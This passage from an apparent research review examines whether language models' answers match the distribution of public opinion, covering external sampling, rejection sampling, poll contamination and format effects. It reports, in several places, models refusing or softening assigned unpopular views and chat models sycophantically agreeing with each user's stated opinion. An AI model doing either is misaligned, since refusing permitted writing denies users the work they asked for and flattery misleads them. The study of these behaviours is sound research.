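
If the user only wants percentages, the open model has supplied them. The closed model could still help by checking the prediction against recent events, but it could also make a good prediction worse. Pairing the two models is more useful when the user wants written replies that reflect the population, such as comments from simulated residents at a planning meeting.

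If an open model predicts the share of people who hold each position, putting those shares in the closed model's prompt and asking it to answer accordingly is unlikely to work, because chat models are poor at sampling from distributions that they can describe. Ordinary software can do the sampling instead. If the predicted shares are 50, 30 and 20%, the software picks one of the three positions at random with those probabilities and prompts the closed model to write a reply from someone who holds it. Over many calls, the positions in the replies will occur in about the predicted shares.

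The match depends on the accuracy of the prediction and on how reliably the closed model writes the position it is assigned. If the predicted shares differ from the population's by a total variation distance of d, and the closed model writes the wrong position in a fraction ε of its replies, the expected shares of the replies differ from the population's by at most d + ε. With a prediction error of 0.10 and wrong positions in 2% of replies, the distance is at most 0.12. Neither SubPOP nor the study by Cao and colleagues tests such a pairing, so neither measures how often a current closed model would refuse to write an unpopular position or soften it.

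Part of the case for training still holds under this reply, since the match comes from an open model whose weights the user controls. But outsiders no longer need to train the closed model, which they can't do. The open model can predict shares only for a question with defined answers, so it can't control the opinions the closed model expresses in the rest of a conversation.

Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, describe a different division of work between an open model and a closed one. Their system changes an open model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and leaves its weights alone. For each question, it selects the six most relevant of 31 values, such as tradition, fairness or karma. For each selected value, it adds a vector to the activations:

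ĥ = h + λv

Here h is the original activation, v is a direction that the researchers associate with the value, and λ controls the strength of the change. They find each direction by comparing the model's activations on texts that express the value with those on texts that oppose it. The altered model then writes a comment from that perspective, and a main model uses the six comments much as in Modular Pluralism.

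VISPA alters activations, which nobody outside the provider can do to a closed model, but its main model receives only text and so can be closed. On the VITAL health benchmark, VISPA had the lowest Jensen-Shannon distance with five of the seven main models. The methods differed little with ChatGPT, the only closed model of the seven, so altering activations made little difference there. VISPA also has the same problem with population weights as EthosAgents.

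## Whether stating a distribution is the same as being aligned to it

A model can report that 40% of a city's residents hold a view and still almost never express that view when someone asks it the question directly. Researchers who ask models for percentages treat an accurate report as a match. Under the definition that Sorensen and colleagues use, an accurate report isn't enough, because a distributionally pluralistic model must give each answer about as often as the population does.

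### A coin with known odds

Meister and colleagues used a biased coin to separate stating a distribution from matching it. Their prompt gives the probability of heads and asks the model to simulate a flip, so the token probability of "H" should equal the given value, but it was often far off. The model came much closer when it stated the odds or wrote a string of 30 flips. Because the prompt supplies the odds, ignorance can't explain the failure, though it might on a survey question.

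The simulation penalty is the percentage by which a model's error rises when it writes a sequence of 30 answers instead of stating percentages. On the survey questions, the penalty was 9% for GPT-3.5, 21% for both GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, 35% for Llama 3 70B and 44% for Claude 3 Opus. A low penalty isn't necessarily a good sign, since GPT-3.5's stated percentages were the least accurate of the five and it therefore had less accuracy to lose.

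These penalties probably understate the gap for someone who asks a question and reads the reply, because a written sequence is partly a description of the distribution. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, GPT-4o wrote lists of 20 outcomes in nearly the same order every time, and its lists of fair coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails, so it was constructing a list with roughly the right totals. When the researchers asked for a list of one, it went back to repeating a single answer. In the benchmark by Meister and colleagues, GPT-4's penalty is 140% when measured from token probabilities instead of the written sequence.

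The study of GPT-4o's lists also gave the model various odds and asked for one answer per call, 200 times. With odds of 70 to 30, it chose the first option every time. With odds of 50, 30 and 20%, it chose the three options 98, 2 and 1% of the time, after rounding. Reversing the 70 to 30 odds reversed the answer, so the model was using the instruction, but only to find the more likely option.

Step-by-step reasoning didn't solve the problem. One prompt had GPT-4o write a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer. For the 70 to 30 odds, a number below 0.7 means the first option. Its numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so it chose the first option every time. Raising the temperature wouldn't help much either. On some targets, the model's score for its top answer was more than 14 units above the next one, on a natural-log scale. A 70 to 30 split would then require a temperature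 of about 14 / ln(0.7/0.3), or 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

More recent models vary in how heavily they favour one answer. With odds of 50, 30 and 20%, Gemini 3 Flash gave its most frequent answer in 66% of replies, GPT-5.4 in 94.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all of them. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each had one server that they chose only about once in a thousand calls.

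Post-training seems to cause much of the departure from the requested odds. OLMo-2's developers published the model after every stage of training, and its average total variation from those odds rose from 0.24 after pretraining to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after the three later stages.

A model that describes public opinion on a question more accurately doesn't necessarily give more representative individual answers to it. Across 100 OpinionQA questions, GPT-4o's error in describing public opinion was almost uncorrelated (0.008) with its error in answering as a series of personas. However, *BehaviorBench* reports that models that are better at one task tend to be better at the other. The main exceptions were models trained on human behaviour, such as Centaur-70B, which ranked second when researchers sampled its answers and last when it stated percentages.

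### The answer a model states and the answer it gives

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu and colleagues looked for the same gap in survey answers by having three models with published weights answer World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each country. The option with the highest token probability differed from the option with the largest stated percentage on 37% of questions.

Neither method was clearly better at identifying the most common human answer. Both scored between 0.75 and 0.81 on a measure that gives partial credit for a nearby option. The stated percentages matched the surveys better overall because their spread was closer to that of people's answers.

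Liu and colleagues want a single distribution that keeps this spread but has the same top answer as the token probabilities. They therefore take a weighted average:

D = w · L + (1 − w) · V

Here L is the distribution from the token probabilities, V is the stated distribution, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. For each model and dataset, w is set to keep D close to V while penalising questions on which D and L have different top answers. Across six models and the three datasets from the 2024 benchmark, this raised agreement on the top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%. The average total variation from human opinion rose from 28.8% to 33.8%.

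The gain in agreement is partly built in, since L is one of the two components and setting w to 1 would produce perfect agreement. The increase in error, about a sixth, is more informative. The researchers choose the balance by subtracting total variation from agreement, with equal weight on each. A user who only wants to know what the public thinks has no reason to accept more error in exchange for agreement with the model.

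Averaging a model's stated distribution with its token probabilities changes the distribution that the researcher reports, but not the model's replies. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion of car-free streets, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change. The model states 45, 35 and 20%, but its token probabilities are 5, 90 and 5%. With a weight of w = 0.25 on the token probabilities, the average is 35, 49 and 16%. Its top answer now matches the model's, but its total variation distance from the residents' distribution has risen from 0.05 to 0.19. If someone asks the model directly, it still recommends exemptions nine times out of ten. The method also requires token probabilities, which the strongest closed models no longer return.

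### Why Mongolia ranked second

Mongolia ranked second among 66 countries and regions in similarity to OLMo-3.1-32B's stated distributions, which partly motivated the weighted average. Mongolia scored 0.888 out of 1, but a uniform guess scores 0.863 for Mongolia, compared with 0.800 for the United States and 0.750 for Myanmar.

A fairer comparison is how far the model gets from a uniform guess's score toward a perfect score. By this measure, Mongolia's result looks mediocre. The model covers 18% of the distance for Mongolia, compared with 46% for the United States (where it scored 0.892) and 7% for Myanmar (where it scored 0.767).

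The prompt in this test also named no country. For each question, the model stated one distribution of how people in general might answer, and Liu and colleagues compared it with all 66 publics. Mongolia's rank is therefore poor evidence of how well the model can estimate Mongolian opinion, because two fairly flat distributions happened to resemble each other.

With the weighted average, Mongolia falls to tenth for this model and drops 11 places on average across all six. The researchers regard this as a correction, and they checked it using BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge about different cultures. In 10 of 12 comparisons, a model's accuracy on each country's questions correlated more strongly with the countries' scores under the weighted average than under the stated distribution. But only 11 countries and regions appear in both datasets, and Mongolia isn't one of them. Comparing each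 score with the uniform guess removes the anomaly more directly and needs no token probabilities.

### Whether the top answer is the right test

Liu and colleagues treat the top answer as the model's behaviour because they assume greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely next token. The model then gives the same answer every time, so its answers can't match the spread of opinion in a divided public, however closely its probabilities do.

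People also often use closed models under other settings. Recent Claude models reject temperatures below 1, and a reasoning model can reach a different answer each time it reasons. The researchers got similar results when they repeated their analysis at temperatures from 0 to 2. But changing the temperature doesn't change which option has the highest token probability, so their agreement measure couldn't detect any effect on the other answers.

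Two distributions can also have the same top answer but very different shares. With odds of 50, 30 and 20%, GPT-4o chose the most likely option most often, but the total variation distance between its answers and the odds was still about 0.48. Conversely, a model that states 41, 39 and 20% but answers in proportions of 39, 41 and 20% would fail the agreement test, even though the distance is only 0.02.

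A better test would be to ask the model the same question many times, at the settings people use, and measure the total variation distance between the distribution of its answers and the percentages it states. This requires only text output. The 37% figure is good evidence that the two distributions often conflict, but it doesn't measure how far apart they are.

### Letting a program draw the view

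If a model can estimate the share of people who hold each position and can write a reply from any position, ordinary software can pick the position at random according to those shares. In the last section, a trained open model supplied the shares, but they can also come from the closed model's own stated percentages, a calibrated version of those percentages, or a poll. Meister and colleagues suggest feeding stated percentages into an outside sampler, although they didn't test it.

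Suppose the estimated shares in another city are 40% for broad expansion, 35% for exemptions and 25% for no change. For each reply, the program draws one view with those probabilities and asks the model to write as a resident who holds it, without mentioning the other views or the shares.

As the last section stated, the total error is at most the estimation error plus the rate at which the model writes the wrong view. To see why, let p be the population's real shares, q the estimated shares and r the shares of views in the replies. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so

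TV(p, r) ≤ TV(p, q) + TV(q, r)

The first term is the estimation error, d. The second depends on how often the model fails to express the view that the program drew. Call that rate ε. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of answers. For any such set, the share of draws inside it can exceed the share of replies inside it only because of cases where the drawn view was in the set and the written view wasn't. Those cases make up at most ε of the total, so TV(q, r) ≤ ε, and therefore

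TV(p, r) ≤ d + ε

If the model fails on view k at a rate of εₖ, then ε = Σ qₖεₖ. If the model always refuses to express a view held by 2% of people, those refusals add at most 0.02 to the error, but they remove that minority's view from the model's answers entirely.

Suppose the model for the city above writes the first two views reliably but turns half of the "no change" replies into requests for exemptions. Then ε is 0.125, and the shares of the replies are 40, 47.5 and 12.5%. If the real shares are 45, 33 and 22%, then d is 0.05 and the bound is 0.175. The actual distance is 0.145, because some of the errors cancel.

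The bound also shows how reliable the writing has to be. On the economic questions in the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6's stated percentages had an average error of 0.142, compared with 0.271 for a uniform guess. With those estimates, the model could write the wrong view in almost 13% of replies before the bound exceeded the error of a uniform guess. Models may well fail less often than that on ordinary political disagreements, since Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that models could, when asked, express values missing from their default replies. They could fail much more often on views they tend to refuse to express.

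A user can estimate ε by having someone who doesn't know the assigned views classify a sample of replies. A second model can do this more cheaply, but it adds its own errors. Grief-Albert and colleagues used a model to sort free-text replies into survey categories, and its agreement with an expert was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. If the writing model refuses, the program should retry with the same view, because drawing a new one would leave out the opinions the model avoids.

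When the number of replies is fixed, the program can also remove the chance variation in the draws by assigning exact quotas, such as 40, 35 and 25 out of 100.

The method controls little beyond how often each view appears. Forty replies in favour of broad expansion may all give the same two reasons. A simulated person who answers several questions also needs a plausible combination of answers. The program would have to draw whole combinations, because drawing each answer separately would reproduce the shuffled respondents that Kumagae and Kaneko used as a baseline.

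### Whether an outside draw counts

The usual way to get random draws from a language model, according to *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), is to ask it to write Python that calls a random-number library. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that a model which needs such a script "has merely memorized the vocabulary of probability", which would mean that only the program has the right distribution.

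The objection is right about the model on its own, since someone who talks to it without the program will still hear mostly one view. But using a random-number generator can't disqualify a system, because every chat model depends on outside randomness. The network computes a probability for each next token, and separate software makes the draw. The program draws from the estimated shares instead of the model's token probabilities. The combined system can therefore meet the distributional definition, as long as the user makes that claim about the system and not about the model alone.

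Some researchers try to have the model make the random draw itself. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) has the model write a random string and use it to choose an option, but the string may not be random. When the dual-seed researchers tried this with Qwen3.5-27B, the model repeatedly began its strings with the same characters. In an intermediate approach, the program supplies a random number and the model converts it into an answer. Gu and colleagues found that strong models can do this when the conversion is simple. This approach has no obvious advantage for surveys, since the program can do the conversion itself without error.

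Varying the prompt is another easy option. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* varied the order of the options and the wording of the question across 100 personas, and GPT-4o's average total variation from Pew results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. The simulated gaps between Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, so the added variety wasn't just noise. But GPT-4o's stated percentages had an error of 0.22 on the same questions, so drawing views from them would be more accurate than varying the prompt whenever ε was below 0.14.

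Training can also improve the sampling itself. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested a small open model on a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads. The model gave heads a probability of 68% before training and 4% after. The best method without training removed only 19% of the error, but the methods tested without training changed only the prompt or the decoding, so they still relied on the model's own probabilities.

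Their training avoids the problem noted earlier, that rewarding answers individually pushes a model towards one of them. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer x gets a reward of 2(q(x) − f(x)), where q(x) is its target share and f(x) is its frequency among the other answers in the group. If an answer's target is 30% and 10% of the others match it, the reward is 0.4. If the target is 50% and 80% of the others match it, the reward is −0.6. A customer of a provider's reinforcement learning service could use this method only if the service let one answer's reward depend on the other answers.

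### Filtering the model's own answers

Rejection sampling is an older statistical method that also works from outside. The user lets the model answer freely and discards enough of the common answers to leave the right proportions. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, set out the standard rule. If Q(x) is the model's share for answer x and P(x) is the target share, keep the answer with probability

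P(x) / (M · Q(x))

where M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x) over all the answers. On average, one answer in M survives.

Suppose the model answers the car-free streets question with shares of 97, 2 and 1%, and the target is again 40, 35 and 25%.

| | Expand broadly | Expand with exemptions | Keep as is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's share, Q | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Target share, P | 40% | 35% | 25% |
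| P / Q | 0.41 | 17.5 | 25 |
| Chance of keeping the answer | 1.6% | 70% | 100% |
| Answers kept per 100 calls | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The largest ratio is 25, so the method needs 25 calls on average for each answer it keeps. Collecting 1,000 answers would take about 25,000 calls, compared with roughly 1,000 if a program assigned the views.

The method also needs accurate figures for Q, especially for the rarest answers. If the model gives an answer 1% of the time, a sample of 100 calls has a 37% chance of missing it. If the user overestimates that share as 2%, the rule produces 46, 40 and 14% instead of 40, 35 and 25%. If the model never gives an answer, the ratio is infinite and filtering cannot produce that answer, though a prompt that assigns the view might still get the model to write it.

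The one advantage of filtering is that it keeps replies the model wrote without an assigned position. That could matter to a researcher studying the model's own reasons, but it doesn't outweigh the drawbacks of filtering for someone who wants a simulated public.

Xiao and colleagues also tried having the model accept or reject each proposed answer. Their prompt describes the target probability, the probability used to generate the proposal, and one proposed outcome. Across target probabilities from 0 to 1, the average error of Llama 3.1 70B fell from about 0.20 with direct sampling to 0.06. They acknowledge that a user could get true random samples by bypassing the model, but they were partly interested in whether a model could do the task in words.

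### Each user sees one reply

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, raise an objection that would apply even to a perfect match. A distribution describes many replies, but each user sees only the reply to their own message, and chat models tend to agree with whatever view the user expresses. If 50% of users favour broad expansion, 30% favour exemptions and 20% favour no change, a model that agrees with everyone will produce exactly those shares. The total variation distance between its replies and its users' opinions is then zero, even though no user has seen a view other than their own.

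A program that draws views at random ignores the user's opinion, but its advice depends on chance. One in five users who ask for advice on car-free streets will hear that the city should keep things as they are, while a neighbour with the same question may hear the opposite. Neither this program nor the agreeable model is a good adviser, and population shares alone can't distinguish them.

Vishwarupe and colleagues want a model to acknowledge the limits of a view, point out where reasonable people disagree, and change its position only for a reason. They accept that population measures are still necessary for what they measure. Their objection is serious for an assistant that gives advice, but it has little force against forecasting or simulation, which need different things from a model.

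A forecaster only needs to know what share of people hold each opinion, so a model that states the distribution accurately is enough. It doesn't matter whether the model would ever express the minority view itself, just as a pollster doesn't have to share the respondents' opinions.

A simulation needs replies that express each view in the right proportion, so stating accurate percentages is not enough. Grief-Albert and colleagues argue that users should choose a model based on whether they need predicted shares or generated text, and they favour pretrained models for text. Users of closed models can't get the pretrained versions, but they can instead get the proportions right by sampling views outside the model.

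Someone who wants advice usually needs one reply that gives the range of positions and the reasons for them, which is the aim of Overton pluralism. The reply can include the estimated shares as a fact about the city, but those shares don't need to determine which position the model favours.

### Who chooses the population

A match also depends on whose opinions count. Suppose a city has 100,000 residents, half of whom want a broad expansion of car-free streets, and 50,000 commuters from outside, a fifth of whom do. The target share is 50% if only residents count and 40% if commuters count equally. No distance measure can determine which target is correct. The city may also want to represent shop owners, but many of them are already residents, and Wu and Bodhwani point out that the usual weighted average doesn't work for overlapping groups.

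Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, only 29 specified both an aim and a measured human population clearly enough for their main classification. The target also describes opinion at a particular time. Grief-Albert and colleagues used an economic survey from 2019 to test models trained on text written up to 2024 or 2025, so some of the measured error may be real change in opinion.

Whoever commissions a forecast or a simulation can name the population and the date. A general-purpose assistant has users in many countries and no obvious reference population, so its provider would have to choose one for them. An outside program at least makes that choice easy to inspect, because the provider can publish the shares as a short list of numbers for others to dispute. If the provider trained the same shares into the model's weights, outsiders could only estimate them by asking the model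 the same question many times.

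## Whether a match carries over to new questions, groups, formats and model versions

A model's estimate is most useful for questions nobody has asked and groups nobody has polled, where there is no survey to check it against. The second disagreement between the rival views is therefore whether a match on published results carries over to new cases. Most outside methods rely on the assumption that it does. Rectification is the main exception, because it uses fresh human answers to the question at hand.

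### Questions with no published answer

A model that read a poll report during training can repeat the figures without being able to predict results it hasn't seen, and this inflates its average score. Suppose it remembers the exact results for a fraction m of the test questions and has an average squared error of G on the rest. Its average error over the whole test is then (1 − m)G. If the questions are otherwise alike, its worth in respondents, the unit that Bang and colleagues use, rises by a factor of 1/(1 − m). For example, a model worth 20 respondents on new questions would appear to be worth 40 if it remembered half the test answers.

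Asking a model to recite survey items is a weak test for contamination. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that 22 of 37 models showed no substantial recall on such a test, but the test can't rule out that a model was trained on a paraphrase of the material. A model can also learn that 60% of Americans support a policy without memorizing how the pollster worded the question. Hu and colleagues argue that SimBench largely avoids contamination because it asks for the distribution of a group's answers. That is less reassuring for opinion polls, since pollsters publish those distributions.

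Polls too recent for any model to have read their results give a better test. On Bang and colleagues' polls from October and November 2026, the sixteen models ranked in almost the same order as on the older surveys (a rank correlation of 0.98). Scores depend heavily on the country, so the next table compares only American questions.

| Worth in respondents | OpinionQA | New US polls |
|---|---|---|
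| Uniform guess | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38 | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.2's worth fell by about a third on the new questions, although a uniform guess was more accurate on them. The model may have recalled some of the older results, which would explain the drop, but the different topics and pollsters could also explain it. Its worth on the new questions was still nearly twelve times that of the uniform guess, so most of its accuracy carried over.

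A new poll can also repeat old questions. In the weekly polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 75 respondents on the 38 questions that appeared in more than one report and 28 on the 208 that appeared in only one. The lower figure is the better guide for a user with a new question.

In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 answer 22 new questions as each of 1,271 people who had taken the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, using their demographic traits and earlier answers. The researchers registered these predictions in July 2026, before 1,161 residents answered the questions, so the model could not have recalled the results.

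The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would mean the same order). Two statistical baselines built from the 2025 answers had rank correlations of only about 0.2. The simulation was much worse at predicting how much people would disagree. The variance of its answers averaged 0.06, compared with 0.10 for real ones. Its rank correlation for variance was 0.31, compared with 0.92 between two random halves of the human sample. This is disappointing for anyone who wants an opinion distribution, because the spread of answers mostly didn't carry over to new questions, even though the averages did.

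Remembered results are most likely to make a model look too accurate when it states percentages, since it can repeat a figure it has read. They also affect calibration, because a rule fitted to questions the model remembers will correct too little on questions it doesn't. The same problem affects the weight a user gives the model's estimates when averaging them with a small sample. When Bang and colleagues estimated that weight from other surveys, it ranged from 0.07 to 2.03 times the right value. The clearest check is to record predictions before fieldwork begins, as Bafna and colleagues did, preferably for questions with no earlier version.

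### Other countries and groups

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (July 2026) reports a test of two closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two with published weights, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The test used ten questions from the General Social Survey, which covers American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers values in 63 countries. For each question, the models received the demographic traits of about 100 real respondents and either predicted each person's answer or gave a probability for each option.

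The researchers compared the models with a demographic lookup, which returns the most common answer among real people with the same traits. They built the lookup from half of the respondents and tested it on people from the other half. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| | General Social Survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, single prediction | 56.3% | 23.6% |
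| Correct answers, option with the highest stated probability | 58.9% | 27.7% |
| Correct answers, demographic lookup | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, single predictions | 0.082 | 0.274 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, stated probabilities | 0.017 | 0.037 |

None of the four models beat the lookup on either survey. On the World Values Survey, their single predictions were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate. As in other studies, the stated distributions came much closer to the human ones, though less so for the World Values Survey. The lookup can only be used when there are human answers to the same question, but where such data already existed, the models added nothing to the prediction of individuals.

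The simulated answers also depended far too much on group membership. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. The partisan errors in the vaccine study were similar but covered a narrower set of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's single predictions roughly doubled the gap between the highest and lowest groups, and the wrong group came out highest in 50% of American comparisons and 72% of international ones. The larger models exaggerated group differences at least as much as the smallest.

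Liu and colleagues, in their 2025 study of global opinion, also tested their eight models without naming a country and compared the distributions the models stated with those of 66 publics. GPT-5 had the best average score (0.862 out of 1). DeepSeek-R1, for which they give the most detail, was closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and furthest from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). Mongolia and Slovakia also ranked near the top, though Mongolia's rank may again reflect how evenly its respondents' answers were spread.

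They then wrote the whole prompt in the main language of each of ten countries. This improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons, including many in which the prompt already named the country or gave real results. When the prompt named China, switching it from English to Chinese raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 0.828 to 0.873. Changing the prompt's language is one of the easiest things a user of a closed model can try, but it didn't always improve the match, so the results need to be checked against real answers.

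The unevenness persists in the strongest models. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 45 respondents on the European Social Survey, but only 17 on Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, the main opinion surveys of Africa and Latin America. The match also varies between groups within a country. Hu and colleagues found that, on questions chosen because groups disagree, SimBench scores fell by 9.9 points when the prompt specified how religious people were, by 5.0 for political affiliation or ideology and by 1.2 for gender.

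Accuracy also varies by topic. *SocioBench* (2025) reports that it depended more on a survey's subject than on its year. In SimBench, the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on conspiracy beliefs, manipulative personality traits and how funny people find jokes. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training makes models less likely to express unusual or disapproved views, which would be a serious problem for anyone using models to measure those views.

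Personas are the outside method most prone to errors about groups, because they rely entirely on the group description. Calibration that applies one rule to everybody can improve the average match while worsening it for some groups, as it did in the study by Kambhatla and colleagues. Training has carried over to groups absent from the training data, but mostly within the United States or to countries in the same survey.

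A random split of questions won't reveal these failures, because every country and group appears on both sides of the split. Researchers should instead leave out a whole country, group or topic and report the result for each one separately. A useful baseline is another population's real answers to the same question. In Bang and colleagues' data, this baseline was worth 9.8 respondents on the older questions, more than any of the five models with published weights.

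### Stronger models and longer reasoning

Larger models generally match opinion better. Hu and colleagues found that the SimBench score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of a model's size, so each further gain needs a larger increase in size. Among closed models, the worth rose from 18 respondents with GPT-6 Luna to 79 with Claude Fable 5.2 on OpinionQA, but only from 7 to 17 on Afrobarometer, so the gap between the two populations widened.

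Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, looked for the cause in pretraining. Across 35 pretrained models with published weights, scores on general benchmarks explained 60% of the variation in how well the models matched opinion in Canada, but 6% in Pakistan. The relationship was stronger for places whose large cities appeared more often in a sample of web text.

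They also estimate that about 83 times more computing power could bring the error for Myanmar close to zero. This looks too optimistic because the calculation extends a straight line until it reaches zero. If the slope of −0.25 is instead the exponent in the power law that the paper uses to define scaling, the same increase would reduce the divergence only from 0.48 to about 0.16. The study also leaves out post-trained models, so it doesn't directly cover closed chat models.

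Longer reasoning has helped much less. In SimBench, o4-mini's score rose from 27.8 to 29.0 when it reasoned for longer, while GPT-4.1's fell from 34.6 to 33.1 when the prompt asked it to think step by step. *Beyond Averages* (2026) reports that explicit reasoning narrowed the range of simulated answers and worsened the match, apparently because the model settled on one justification. In a test described in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), a higher effort setting made Claude Opus 5 reason more often but did not make its choices less concentrated.

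*Beyond Facts* (2026) reports an exception. When GPT-5.1 estimated how opinion was distributed across a set of viewers' comments, more reasoning helped, up to a medium level. The prompt in that task contains the opinions, so the model can count them. Reasoning is less likely to help when the model doesn't know what people think. None of these tests covers GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2, so the result could differ for those models.

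### From multiple choice to free text

Almost all of these scores come from multiple-choice questions, but people usually read a model's replies as prose. In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models give different judgements when they choose an option than when they write freely, and warned against treating one format as representative. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) followed this up in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, using 158 OpinionQA questions about gender and three small open models. Each model chose an option, rated its agreement with every option, or wrote a free reply that another model sorted into the original options.

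The format changed which model looked best. Mistral 7B was the closest to the public when each reply yielded a single option, and the furthest away when it rated its agreement. Gemma 3 12B did the opposite. Part of this reversal comes from how ratings are converted to percentages. If a model's average ratings for three options are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, dividing each by their sum gives 45, 30 and 25%. These percentages describe strength of agreement, and there is no reason they should equal shares of people. Merzlyakova and colleagues acknowledge that this method partly explains the better scores for ratings.

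For Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B, the distance from the public was similar whether they chose an option or wrote freely, but they may still have expressed different views in the two formats. If the public is evenly divided, a model that always answers yes is as far from it as one that always answers no. To find out whether the views matched, a researcher would have to compare the two sets of answers directly.

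Even when the format stays multiple choice, reversing the order of the options can change a model's answers. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, it changed about 10% of the two Claude models' answers to the American questions, compared with 1 to 3% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. On the World Values Survey, it changed 14% of Sonnet's answers and 23% of Haiku's.

The results of free-text tests can depend on how the prompts are worded and how the replies are converted into answers that can be counted. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) measures political stance using requests that resemble real chat messages. It reports that the filler words needed to make a template grammatical often carry a stance themselves, which shifts the result. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) describes a set of fixed rules for converting replies that was right for 97.6% of 127 replies checked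 by hand. Most of those replies were refusals or invalid answers, so the figure is weaker evidence of accuracy on replies that take a position.

Classification errors enter the measured distribution in a predictable way. If rₖ is the real share of replies that express view k, and Cⱼₖ is the probability that the classifier labels view k as view j, the measured share of view j is

oⱼ = Σ Cⱼₖ rₖ

Suppose 50% of replies about car-free streets support broad expansion, 30% favor exemptions and 20% favor no change. The classifier mislabels a fifth of the exemption replies as support for broad expansion and a tenth of the no-change replies as requests for exemptions, so the measured shares are 56, 26 and 18%. The classifier is right 92% of the time, but the distribution is off by 0.06, and collecting more replies won't reduce that error.

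Rare views suffer most. If 5% of replies express a view, and the classifier misses a fifth of them but wrongly finds the view in 5% of all other replies, the measured share is 0.8 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 8.75%. A researcher who knows the two error rates can undo this:

r = (o − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of true cases that the classifier finds, and f is the share of other replies that it wrongly counts. In the example, (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) gives back 5%. Both rates have to come from hand-labelled replies by the same model on the same topic, because the classifier may be more or less accurate on another model's style.

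Methods that work on option letters, such as rescaling token probabilities or training on answer shares, are the most likely to fail when the format changes. It is safer to have a program draw a view and assign it to the model before it writes, although the model may still soften that view. To test either approach, a user can ask the same questions in open form, have people who don't know the expected answers label a sample of the responses, and measure the total variation distance between the shares of each view in the free-text and multiple-choice answers.

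### When the provider changes the model

A provider can update a closed model, change its settings or withdraw it. Bafna and colleagues used gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, a dated name that refers to a fixed snapshot, but only while OpenAI offers it. Once OpenAI retires GPT-4.1 in January 2027, outsiders won't be able to rerun the study on the same model through OpenAI's interface. Users can keep a copy of a model with published weights, which avoids this problem.

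Bang and colleagues gave three successive versions of OpenAI's Sol model the same prompts in November 2026. The next table shows how many respondents each version was worth, as an example of how much a new version can matter.

| Model | Older questions | New polls | Weekly polls, no data in prompt | Weekly polls, half the poll in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.2 | 21.6 | 19 | 29 |
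| GPT-6 Sol | 15.6 | 26.2 | 21 | 32 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20.3 | 32.2 | 24 | 47 |

All the changes in the table are improvements, and the versions have different names, so the table shows what happens when a user moves to a successor, not what an unannounced update would do. The value of a prompt can also change more than the model's accuracy without data. Between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, the worth rose by 3 respondents without data and by 15 with half the poll in the prompt.

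The cheaper Luna model shows more clearly that checking only the basic estimates can miss a change between versions. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna were almost equally accurate on the older questions (9.8 and 9.6) and equally accurate on the new polls (14.4 for both). But when the prompt gave the result for the whole population and asked about party groups, GPT-5.6 Luna's estimates were worth 24 respondents and GPT-6 Luna's were worth 36.

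A prompt change that helps one model version may not help the next. In the 2025 study of global opinion, writing the prompt in German raised GPT-4's match with Germany from 0.847 to 0.877 when the prompt named no country. With the same change, GPT-5's score barely changed, going from 0.883 to 0.880.

Corrections tuned to one model version can make a later version's estimates worse. The earlier temperature scaling example used T = 2 to flatten an overconfident estimate. If a new version estimates the real shares of 50, 30 and 20% exactly, the old correction changes them to 42, 32 and 26%, an error of 0.08. Calibration rules, fixed averaging weights and tuned prompts all carry this risk. Rectification is less vulnerable because it measures the current model's errors on a new sample each time, as long as all the predictions come from one version.

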